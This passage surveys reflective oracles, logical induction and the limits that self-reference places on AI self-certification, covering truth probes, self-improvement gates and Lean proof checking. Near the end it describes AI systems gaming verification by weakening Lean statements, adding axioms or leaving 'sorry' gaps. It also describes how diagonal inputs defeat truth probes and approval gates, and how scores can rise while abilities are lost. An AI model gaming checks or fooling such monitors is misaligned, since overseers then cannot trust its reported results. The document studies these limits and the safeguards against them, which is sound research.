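The proof leaves open whether an agent's certainties can all be transparent to it. The paper notes that RKf may still have models in which every instance of the scheme is true. The contradiction arises only when the agent treats the scheme as one of its own axioms, because step 5 applies necessitation to a sentence proved using the scheme.

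Infinite additivity causes a different conflict. Under finite additivity, the probability that one of finitely many mutually exclusive alternatives holds is the sum of their probabilities. Infinite additivity extends this rule to infinite lists of alternatives. It rules out a lottery over all the whole numbers in which each number has probability 0 of winning but some number is certain to win. It also implies that if φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on all have probability 1, then so does "for all n, φ(n)".

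McGee's theorem applies to any agent in classical logic that adopts this last principle as an axiom alongside necessitation. His proof still works when "has probability 1" replaces "is true". Infinite additivity replaces the axiom for "for all", and the fact that a sentence and its negation cannot both be certain replaces the axiom for "not". The agent proves that γ is certain, that this is certain, and so on for every finite number of repetitions, but it also proves that certainty fails at some number of repetitions. Its theory is therefore ω-inconsistent, like FS.

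The "f" version of the theory, RKf, therefore requires only finite additivity. Christiano's reflective functions also violate infinite additivity. For the sentence Z, equivalent to P(⌜Z⌝) = 0, the agent is certain that P(⌜Z⌝) is at least 1/n for some n, yet gives probability 0 to each particular n being the first such number, which is the lottery that infinite additivity forbids. Campbell-Moore's fixed points can keep infinite additivity over the standard numbers, if the weights on the worlds obey it, because they do not require "λ or not λ" to be certain.

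## Reflective oracles and logical induction, 2015 to 2017

Christiano's reflective probability functions exist, but no program can compute one. Two later constructions, both developed largely at MIRI, came closer to something a machine can compute. Reflective oracles deal only with the outputs of programs, not the truth of sentences. Logical induction still assigns probabilities to sentences, but allows them to start out wrong and improves them day by day.

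### An oracle for programs that call the oracle

One program can predict another by running it. This fails when two programs try to predict each other, because each waits for the other to finish. No prediction method could always be right, since a program could look up the prediction of its own output and return the opposite. A halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but in general it cannot predict programs that call a halting oracle.

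*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) described an oracle that answers questions about programs that can call the same oracle. The programs return 0 or 1 and can flip coins, so each has some probability of returning 1. Each question is whether a given program M returns 1 with probability above a given rational number p.

| Probability that M returns 1 | The oracle's answer |
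|---|---|
| above p | 1 |
| below p | 0 |
| exactly p | 0 or 1, possibly at random |

An oracle is reflective if it follows this table for every program that is certain to halt.

Let M be the program that sends the oracle the query (M, 1/2) and returns the opposite of the answer. M can refer to itself because a program can contain a description of its own code, much as the diagonal lemma lets a sentence refer to its own code number. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Then M returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

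1. Suppose that 1 − q is above 1/2. Then the oracle must answer 1, so q is 1 and 1 − q is 0, a contradiction.
2. Suppose that 1 − q is below 1/2. Then the oracle must answer 0, so q is 0 and 1 − q is 1, another contradiction.
3. So 1 − q is exactly 1/2. The oracle answers 1 half the time, which the last row of the table allows, and M returns 1 half the time.

If M queries the oracle with a threshold of 0.3 instead, then by the same argument M returns 1 with probability 0.3 and the oracle returns 1 with probability 0.7.

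The oracle answers at random when the threshold equals the probability that M returns 1, whereas Christiano's function has slight uncertainty about its own exact values. A program can still measure its own probability of returning 1, or another program's, by asking about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten calls determine the probability to within 1/1024. If one of the thresholds equals the probability exactly, either answer leaves the correct value at the edge of the remaining interval.

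The existence proof again uses a version of Kakutani's theorem. It starts with trial probabilities for all the oracle's answers and all the programs' outputs. It then revises the answers according to the table and the outputs by following each program for one step of its computation. When the threshold exactly equals the probability being tested, the table allows a range of answers, as Kakutani's theorem permits. The theorem therefore gives a set of probabilities that the revision can leave unchanged, and these probabilities describe a reflective oracle.

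With such an oracle, an agent can reason about other agents as capable as itself. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. If both players were programs that predicted each other with certainty, whichever was about to lose would switch. Fallenstein and colleagues have each player write a program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the player's expected payoffs from heads and tails, on a scale from 0 to 1. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when heads is better. The player asks the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2, then shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. The result is always a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, each player shows heads half the time.

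### How far a reflective oracle is computable

No program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers. Suppose a program could calculate, to any precision, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to a given query. Let M′ be a program that calculates this probability for the query (M′, 1/2) to within 1/3, and returns 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. M′ uses no randomness, so its probability of returning 1 is either 0 or 1, and the oracle's answer must always match what M′ returns. But a precision of 1/3 is enough to determine the oracle's answer, and M′ returns the opposite, which is a contradiction. The program M above avoided this contradiction because it used a single random answer from the oracle rather than the probability of that answer.

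The 2015 existence proof gave no method for finding a reflective oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, found one that is limit-computable, meaning a program can guess each answer probability and keep revising the guess so that it approaches the correct value.

1. List all possible queries. At stage k, consider tables that give each of the first k queries an answer probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.
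2. Run the programs in those queries for k steps, using the table whenever they call the oracle. Reject the table if the results already conflict with its answers.
3. If the table survives, look for a finer table at stage k + 1 that agrees with it closely enough. If there is none, go back and try another table.

Because a reflective oracle exists, its suitably rounded values are never ruled out at any stage, so the search can always continue. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the program changes its choice there only finitely often. It eventually keeps the right one, but nobody watching can tell when it has done so. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the result to programs with more than two possible outputs.

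Programs that may run forever need a weaker rule. The oracle must answer 1 if the program returns 1 with a probability above p, and 0 if it returns 0 with a probability above 1 − p. Otherwise it may answer either way. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and return 1 if it finds one. If the conjecture is false, the oracle must answer 1 when p is 1/2. If the conjecture is true, the program never stops, and the oracle may still answer 1, so that answer does not show whether the conjecture is true. Leike and colleagues prove that programs cannot in general use reflective oracles to decide which programs halt. An agent with a reflective oracle can assign a probability to the event that it outputs a given sentence, but the oracle gives it no general way to learn whether the sentence is true.

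### Prices for sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) returned to assigning probabilities to sentences. A coherent probability function must already be certain about every digit of π, but a real reasoner has not yet done the calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore describe a reasoner who publishes new probabilities every day, and they judge these probabilities as one might judge market prices.

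- The reasoner works with a theory T, which is assumed to be consistent. By day n, a slow proof search has produced a finite list of theorems, Dₙ. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n symbols.
- The price Pₙ(φ) is a rational number from 0 to 1, and serves as the reasoner's probability for φ on day n. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. At a price of 0.75, anyone can buy or sell shares in φ for 75 cents each.
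- A trader is a series of daily orders. Each order specifies how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to that day. The quantities must vary continuously with the prices.
- A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write its order for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

Many sentences are never proved or refuted, so "Logical Induction" values a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. Suppose T proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents pays $5. Once "φ or ψ" is in Dₙ, every remaining assignment makes at least one of φ and ψ true, so the shares are worth at least $10 in total.

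A trader exploits the market if its possible losses, over all days and all remaining assignments, stay below some fixed sum while its possible gains have no upper limit. For example, if the price of 1 + 1 = 2 stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Its possible losses would stop growing once the sentence was proved, and from then on it would gain 50 cents a day. Prices meet the logical induction criterion, and form a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

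Most proofs of the criterion's many consequences show that if the prices lacked some good property, a trader could profit from it again and again. For example, if the price of φ kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The price of every sentence must therefore converge, and the limiting prices are coherent.

Prices can also become accurate before a proof is found. Take a slow program that returns 0, 1 or 2 for every input, although T cannot prove that it does so for all inputs. For each n, the sentence "the program returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is a theorem, but the shortest proof may consist of running the program, which could take far longer than n days. The sentences are quick to write down, however. If their prices on day n kept falling below 0.99, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and repeat. So the price of the nth sentence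 on day n approaches 1, however long its proof takes. Similarly, if the late digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price on day n of the claim that a suitably distant digit is a 7 approaches 0.1.

### The algorithm and its cost

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can calculate such prices. The program simulates the traders and sets prices that leave them almost nothing to gain.

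1. List all pairs of a program and a time limit that is a polynomial in n. Run each program up to its limit, and count it as placing no order if it hasn't produced a valid one by then. The list includes every efficiently computable trader.
2. For every trader and every whole number b, make a version with a budget of b dollars by shrinking any order that could take its losses beyond b.
3. Combine all these versions into one large trader, the firm. The version of trader number k with budget b gets the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, and a trader joins on day k. The weights shrink so fast that the firm can never lose more than $2.
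4. Choose today's prices. Consider the operation that adds the number of shares the firm wants to buy to each price, subtracts the number it wants to sell, and stops at 0 or 1. The firm's orders are continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem some list of prices stays unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only what already costs $1 and sells only what already costs nothing, so it cannot gain.
5. Search for rational prices close enough to these that the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n under any assignment of truth values.

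The firm's gains over all days therefore total less than $1. If any efficiently computable trader exploited the market, one of its budgeted versions would too. The firm holds a fixed fraction of that version's trades, and its losses on all the others are limited, so its gains would be unlimited, which contradicts the $1 limit. So no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market.

Step 5 takes an enormous amount of computation because it goes through possible lists of prices and checks each against every assignment of truth values to the sentences being traded. With m sentences there can be 2ᵐ assignments, so 100 sentences could require more than 10³⁰ checks for a single list. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. They don't give its running time, which they call "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the program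 lists traders and rational numbers. Allowing only faster traders would reduce the computation, but the prices would then miss patterns that slower traders could have found.

### Knowing today's prices

The prices come from a program, so sentences of arithmetic can describe them. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be sentences that a program can write down efficiently, and let ψₙ be the sentence

0.6 < Pₙ(⌜φₙ⌝) < 0.8.

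By the introspection theorem, the price of ψₙ on day n approaches 1 on days when that day's price of φₙ is inside this range by some margin, and approaches 0 on days when the price of φₙ is outside it by some margin. The margin may shrink towards 0 as n grows, and the endpoints of the range may change from day to day.

A trader enforces this by comparing prices. Suppose φₙ costs 70 cents and ψₙ costs 50 cents. The trader's order can depend on today's prices, so the trader buys ψₙ. Recomputing Pₙ(φₙ) later confirms that ψₙ is true, so T eventually proves it and the share pays $1. The margin is necessary because orders must be continuous in the prices, so a trader can't switch abruptly from selling to buying when the price of φₙ crosses 0.6.

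The theorem resembles probabilistic reflection, except that the prices of true reports only approach 1. In return, a program can calculate the prices.

### A belief that a scanner can read

The paradox-resistance theorem covers threshold sentences. Choose a rational number p between 0 and 1, and use the diagonal lemma to construct, for each day n, a sentence χₙ for which T proves

χₙ if and only if Pₙ(⌜χₙ⌝) < p.

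Then the price of χₙ on day n approaches p as n grows.

Garrabrant and colleagues explain the case p = 0.8 with a story. A friend has a brain scanner that reads your beliefs precisely, and asks how likely you find this claim: "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, you make it false, and vice versa. As 10 a.m. approaches, your probability should move so close to 80% that you can't tell which side the scanner will find it on.

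Suppose the experiment is repeated every day with a new claim, and a trader can buy and sell shares in that claim at your probability. The table shows what someone who knew the exact reading could earn.

| Probability at 10 a.m. | The claim is | Profitable trade | Gain per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | true | buy | $0.30 |
| 0.79 | true | buy | $0.21 |
| 0.80 | false | sell | $0.80 |
| 0.90 | false | sell | $0.90 |

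Every row has a profitable trade, so a trader that bought below 0.80 and sold at 0.80 or above would profit at any price. The continuity rule excludes this trader because its order would jump from buying to selling at 0.80.

But a continuous trader can still profit from any probability that stays clearly away from 0.8. Suppose a trader buys one share when the price is 0.79 or less, evenly reduces the amount as the price rises, and buys nothing from 0.795 upwards. It then buys only when the claim is true. If it waits for each claim to be settled before buying again, it never risks more than $1, and it gains at least 21 cents whenever it buys a full share. It would therefore exploit you if your probability were 0.79 or less on infinitely many days. Another trader can sell one share at 0.81 or more and nothing at 0.805 or less, gaining at least 81 cents per full share. Your probability must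 therefore eventually stay between 0.79 and 0.81, and traders with narrower limits force it even closer to 0.8.

The criterion implies that the share of true claims so far must keep returning arbitrarily close to 80%. Otherwise a trader could profit even if your probability stayed close to 0.8. If your probability were always 0.7999, every claim would be true, and a trader that bought one share a day would gain about 20 cents each time. If the claims were true on half the days, a trader that sold one share a day would gain about 30 cents a day on average. The true and false days also cannot follow a simple pattern. If every fifth claim were false, a trader could sell only on those days and gain about 80 cents each time.

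The price of χₙ on day n is a definite rational number, so calculating it after day n settles whether χₙ is true. The price of χₙ then moves towards 0 or 1. The theorem therefore describes the price of each new sentence χₙ on its own day n, and doesn't imply that any one sentence's price stays at 0.8.

### Trusting later prices

Other theorems concern prices on later days. One guarantees that today's price of φₙ approaches the price that the reasoner expects it to have on a chosen later day. This alone is a weak kind of trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* gives the example of a reasoner that assigns φ probability 0.5 and expects to learn later whether φ is true, but then to assign it probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The expected later probability is 0.5, as the theorem requires, yet the reasoner has good reason to distrust its later self.

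The self-trust theorem excludes such cases. Roughly, it guarantees that

Pₙₒw(φ, given that Pₗₐₜₑᵣ(φ) > p) is at least p.

If the insane reasoner supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 0.95, it concludes that φ is false. On the same supposition, a logical inductor gives φ a probability of about 0.95 or more, even if its current probability for φ is low. This condition takes the place of proof reflection, which guarantees that φ is true if φ is provable. Here the inductor relies on its later confidence in φ, which only makes φ probable.

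Taken literally, the rough version is false. Let χ be equivalent to "my later probability for χ is below 0.5". Given that the later probability is above 0.5, χ is certainly false, so the present probability should be 0. The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition with a gradual one. Let I be a number that is 0 if the later price is at most p, 1 if it exceeds p by some small δ, and in between if the price is in between. Then, as n grows,

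the expected value of "I if φₙ is true, otherwise 0" is at least p times the expected value of I,

apart from an error that shrinks to 0. Dividing by the expected value of I gives the rough version, with the sharp threshold blurred. The reasoner can therefore defer to its later prices in general and still recognise that it could outdo them on a paradoxical sentence if it knew their exact values.

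Trust in the theory T has similar limits. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "T has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1. Garrabrant and colleagues admit this is unimpressive by itself, since a program that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would do the same. But if a program efficiently lists inconsistent theories, the price on day n of "the nth theory is inconsistent" also approaches 1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to have been found.

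Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes the unrestricted sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent", and the probability a logical inductor assigns to any such sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The inductor becomes confident that no contradiction will turn up within any computable bound, but never fully confident that there is none. The limit-computable reflective function did worse, assigning probability 0 to the consistency of its own theory.

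### No guarantee for a single sentence today

All these theorems describe what happens as n grows, and none gives a day by which the prices are good. The criterion forbids only unlimited gains, and a trader can gain only a finite amount in a finite number of days. The criterion would still hold if one replaced the prices of the first million days with arbitrary numbers. An agent whose price for φ today is 0.99 therefore can't cite the criterion as evidence that φ is true, or even that its own description of that price is reliable yet.

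No program can calculate, for every theorem φ and every margin, a deadline after which the price of φ stays within that margin of 1. If one could, we could decide whether any sentence is provable by running two searches side by side. The first search looks for a proof. The second looks for a margin and a day past its deadline when the price is still below 1 by more than that margin. If the sentence has no proof, its price settles below 1, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches would always finish, which would give us a program that decides provability, and no such program exists for a theory like Peano arithmetic.

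The guarantees cover only sequences of sentences that an efficient program can generate. On any given day, the algorithm gives a price above 0 to only finitely many sentences, so infinitely many theorems have a price of exactly 0. Someone with enough computing power could pick one of these theorems each day, and the price would be as wrong as possible every time. This doesn't contradict the guarantees, because no efficient program can produce that sequence. But it means they don't protect an agent from an adversary who can calculate its prices and choose questions accordingly.

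The algorithm also provides no method for choosing what to think about or how to act. An agent facing the Löbian obstacle could use self-trust to assess its later beliefs, but it would still need a rule for choosing successors and a reason to think the prices were already reliable when it had to choose.

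## What the theorems say about trained AI systems

A language model learns to predict text from examples, and nobody gives it axioms or a provability predicate. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, points out that nobody had to build self-reference into these models either. Apart from the instructions that tell a model its name and role, the neural networks, training process and hardware contain no self-reference. The models can discuss themselves because they can discuss anything their training text covers. Aaronson compares this to computers, which can run programs that take their own code as input, although nobody designed that ability separately.

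Aaronson's observation is about how to build intelligence, not how to certify truth, and it does not exempt trained systems from Tarski's theorem. A diagonal sentence only needs a language that can describe the system's outputs, such as English. But the theorems of Gödel and Löb also assume a consistent theory whose outputs include everything that follows from its axioms, while a language model's answers can contradict one another and vary from one run to the next. Anyone claiming that a theorem limits a trained system therefore has to check whether the system meets that theorem's assumptions.

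### A classifier that reads truth from activations

As a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. True and false sentences often produce activations that differ along a fixed direction, so a simple classifier, called a truth probe, can tell many of them apart. Safety researchers hope to use these probes to detect when a model outputs something that its own activations indicate is false.

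Jansma's *Truth is not a direction* applies Tarski's argument to these probes by feeding the model the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe scores the sentence true, the sentence is false, and if the probe scores it false, it is true. Jansma concludes that no definable probe can capture truth exactly for a language rich enough to describe the probe and its outputs.

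He also tried this on Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model. He averaged the activations for true sentences and for false ones, took the difference between the averages as the truth direction, and fitted a classifier, or probe, to each sentence's position along it. After training on 120 labelled sentences, the probe classified 94% of 36 new ones correctly. It misclassified only arithmetical sentences, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". Its scores were erratic on sentences about the probe itself. It scored "This sentence is written in English" correctly, so self-reference alone did not cause the erratic scores.

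The erratic scores add little to the proof. The probe is a fixed calculation, so it gives the diagonal sentence a definite score, and that score makes the sentence either true or false. The probe misclassifies the sentence, which is an error and not a contradiction, and a steady score would be just as wrong. The scores may be erratic simply because the model had no way to learn which classifier "the truth probe" refers to, since Jansma trained the probe after the model was finished.

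Jansma notes that treating the scores as degrees of truth does not help, because the threshold sentence from Łukasiewicz logic brings the problem back. Allowing the probe to abstain helps with sentences such as "the probe does not label this sentence true".

| Probe's output | The sentence is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | a mistake |
| false | true | a mistake |
| don't know | true | no mistake, but a missed truth |

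The third output has to mean "don't know". If it meant "neither true nor false", it would be a false claim about the sentence. A probe with this third output can therefore be right whenever it outputs "true" or "false", but it cannot output one of those two for every sentence.

### Mistakes that better training might remove

The measured failures of truth probes do not involve self-reference. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that a model's truth direction varies strongly between layers and also depends on the type of task. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on factual statements fail to detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and probes trained on sycophancy fail on factual statements. Training on all the domains together still produced a general direction.

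*Truth is universal* proposes that models have one direction for truth in general and another that depends on whether the statement contains a negation. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences would mix the two and could go wrong on negated ones. A reader discussing this proposal asked whether the general direction is a basic feature of the model or a blend of several others. A probe would be more likely to fail if it were a blend. The discussion of *How well do truth probes generalise* describes earlier experiments on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which suggested that probes carry over to new kinds of statement better in larger models.

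Another difficulty is deciding how to label content that is neither true nor false when training the probe. For example, "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" could be labelled true, false or neither. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) trains a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then measures how far its boundary moves when the definition of truth changes.

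More data, a better choice of layer or a larger model may reduce all these errors. No amount of training can remove the error on the diagonal sentence, but the ordinary errors matter far more to anyone who relies on a probe, because they affect statements that people want to check.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know". A group of people trusts it if everyone in the group assumes it is accurate. It is human-level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

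One example is certifying that a program stops on every input. The proof uses a program G, which takes as input a program P and a record of a run of the AI system, A.

1. G checks whether the record shows a possible run of A in which A certifies P. If it does not, G stops.
2. If it does, G runs P on the same input and then returns a different output from P's.
3. Suppose that A is accurate. Then G always stops, because it runs P only if A has certified that P stops.
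4. Suppose that A certified G. Give G its own code and the record of that run. G would then run itself on the same input, which would start another copy, and so on forever. The certificate would be false.
5. So an accurate A never certifies G, although anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove by step 3 that G always stops.

The people in step 5 rely on an extra premise, that A can be trusted, rather than on superior insight. If that premise is false, their proof fails. They are like the outside observer who assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human insight exceeds any machine's. Designers could train a new version of A to certify G, but the new version would fail on a program built from its own code.

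A variant of the theorem covers real systems, which have limited time. For any time limit T, there is a program with a short proof that, if A is accurate, the program does not stop within T steps. The program runs A on the question of whether it will stop within T steps, and stops if A answers "no". An early "no" would make the program stop within the limit, so the answer would be wrong. An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps.

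Another variant replaces accuracy with calibration. If A answers "it stops" with probability p, the program's actual chance of stopping must be within 0.25 of p. Panigrahy and Sharan show that any such system that always finishes must abstain on some program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99. This calibration requirement is much stricter than the ordinary one, which requires only that about 70% of claims made with 70% confidence be true. The 0.25 margin applies to every program, and a program without randomness has a chance of either 0 or 1.

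Current language models sometimes give wrong answers, so they are not accurate in this sense, and the main theorem does not restrict them. An accurate system might lose very little by abstaining on programs like G, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that it could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. They also speculate that questions that involve running the system on itself may become plausible as systems become more general.

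### Automatic approval of self-improvements

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that proposes changes to itself and an automatic gate, such as a test suite or another model, that accepts or rejects each change. The gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete.

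The proof builds a candidate that runs the gate on its own code. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 and 0 otherwise, and the current agent scores 0. The candidate outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so it is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it. Moser and colleagues describe this result as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, which was published in 1953. According to that theorem, if a property depends only on what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property.

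Several weaker requirements are also impossible to meet. The gate cannot always find an improvement in a list that contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. A randomized gate cannot keep its error rate to a third or less. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to find but does not remove it.

Giving up completeness is enough to avoid the theorem. A gate that rejects everything is sound, though useless. A more useful gate accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that the change is an improvement, as in the Gödel machine that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. Such a gate rejects infinitely many real improvements, and it is sound only if its proof system is. By Löb's theorem, the agent can't in general prove that its own proof system is sound, so its designers have to establish that. The theorem about gates also doesn't apply to a gate that consults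 a person, because it isn't a purely automatic procedure.

Real gates usually test a finite number of candidates for a limited time. Moser and colleagues show that exhaustive testing can then find a candidate that performs better within the time limit, whenever one exists. A candidate cannot finish running the gate inside itself during a test, because the gate takes longer than any single test.

But performance within the time limit can improve while the agent loses abilities. For example, suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, all too slowly for the test, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and makes the agent fail another. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen to five. The gate accepted every update. This failure involves no self-reference, and for a deployed system it is a more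 realistic danger than the diagonal candidate. Occasional tests with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

### Can an agent certify its own general intelligence?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from Rice's theorem. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) relative to a set of tasks, how often each occurs, a performance measure and a resource budget. It defines self-certification as an agent running a procedure that always correctly determines, from any agent's description, whether that agent is an AGI. Majumdar argues that no such procedure exists, and that plans for repeated self-improvement that depend on one are therefore ill-posed.

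This definition requires far more than an agent needs to certify itself. If only one agent has to be classified, either a procedure that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" will be correct. The hard part for the agent is having good grounds for its answer, which undecidability does not address. Likewise, an agent that approves a successor needs a verdict on that successor, not on all possible agents.

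The use of Rice's theorem is also doubtful, because the theorem concerns programs that may run without limit, while Majumdar's agents must stay within fixed budgets. With finitely many short tasks and known probabilities, one could in principle decide whether an agent is an AGI by simulating every case. The paper adds a version of the argument modelled on Tarski's theorem, about a formula that a theory proves for exactly the agents that are AGIs. Searching for proofs would eventually confirm each AGI, but the assumptions don't guarantee a proof of the negation for every other agent. For those agents the search might never end, so it is not the decision procedure that the argument needs.

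*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) applies the classical theorems more directly. It assumes that a system's reasoning component is a consistent theory with enough arithmetic and axioms that can be listed mechanically. It counts a sentence as solved only if this theory proves or refutes it. The familiar limits then follow, including Löb's limit on what a theory can prove about the reliability of its own proofs, and they hold for every larger version of the system.

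The theorems' assumptions fit a theorem prover better than a language model. A model might correctly judge a sentence that its supposed theory leaves open, by guessing or by adopting a new axiom, but the definition would not count this as a solution. Such an answer wouldn't be a certificate, since the model could equally have guessed wrong. Still, the theorems limit only what the system can prove from fixed axioms, so they don't rule out correct answers that it can't prove.

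### Having an outside program check the proof

An AI system can also submit its proofs to a separate checker. In Lean, a formal language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The kernel rejects invalid steps from any source, so the proof's author doesn't have to be reliable. Scientific American reports that a system built by Math, Inc., turned a paper on the best way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean code, which have since passed verification.

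The kernel certifies only that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and whatever premises the statement includes. Somebody still has to check that the statement means the same as the original theorem. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warns that a successful kernel check can certify the wrong theorem. *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications* (2023) objects that a learned translation isn't guaranteed to be sensible, and that there is usually no record of why the system chose it. Standard tests of theorem provers don't measure translation. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Compilation* that those tests supply the formal statement, whereas a system that starts from prose has to write it.

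Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that checking a Lean proof doesn't certify the prose proof it was meant to translate, even when the Lean statement is faithful to the original claim. In one example, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a proof that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, which the kernel accepted.

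Their main example is OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version. In one lemma, the written proof bounds the derivatives of a solution using four additional derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem uses five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other. They also claim that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs stop. Like the other impossibility results, this one concerns the general problem, and a reader may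 still be able to resolve the ambiguities when translating a particular proof.

Whether a machine-checked proof is enough depends on what one wants to certify. In *EconCSLib* (2026), a library of formalised economics research, an AI system writes the Lean code, a person checks the translated definitions and theorem statements, and Lean checks the proofs. This is enough to establish that a theorem is true, and the person can ignore thousands of lines of proof. It does not certify the original paper's argument, which matters to readers who want to reuse the paper's intermediate results or learn its method. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) makes the related philosophical argument that the existence of a formal derivation does not justify a written proof unless the derivation corresponds to that proof.

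Translation can also cause a checker to reject correct proofs. In user studies of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean, experts judged 56 of 137 proofs fully correct. The system marked 11 of those 56 as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete.

When the same AI system writes both the statement and the proof, it can make its task easier by weakening the statement, adding a convenient axiom, or leaving a gap with Lean's keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes safeguards against all three. A separate agent writes the statement before the prover starts, the prover cannot change it, and the checker rejects gaps and any axiom that is not on an approved list. These statements are about a Lean translation of a Rust program. Testing provides evidence, but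 not proof, that the translation behaves like the original.

An AI system can get the first strength of self-certification for any output it can prove in Lean, as long as the Lean statement accurately expresses that output and an outside checker verifies the proof. Gödel's second theorem applies to Lean's logic too, so the general assurance that whatever Lean accepts is true has to come from people's reasons for trusting its kernel and axioms.
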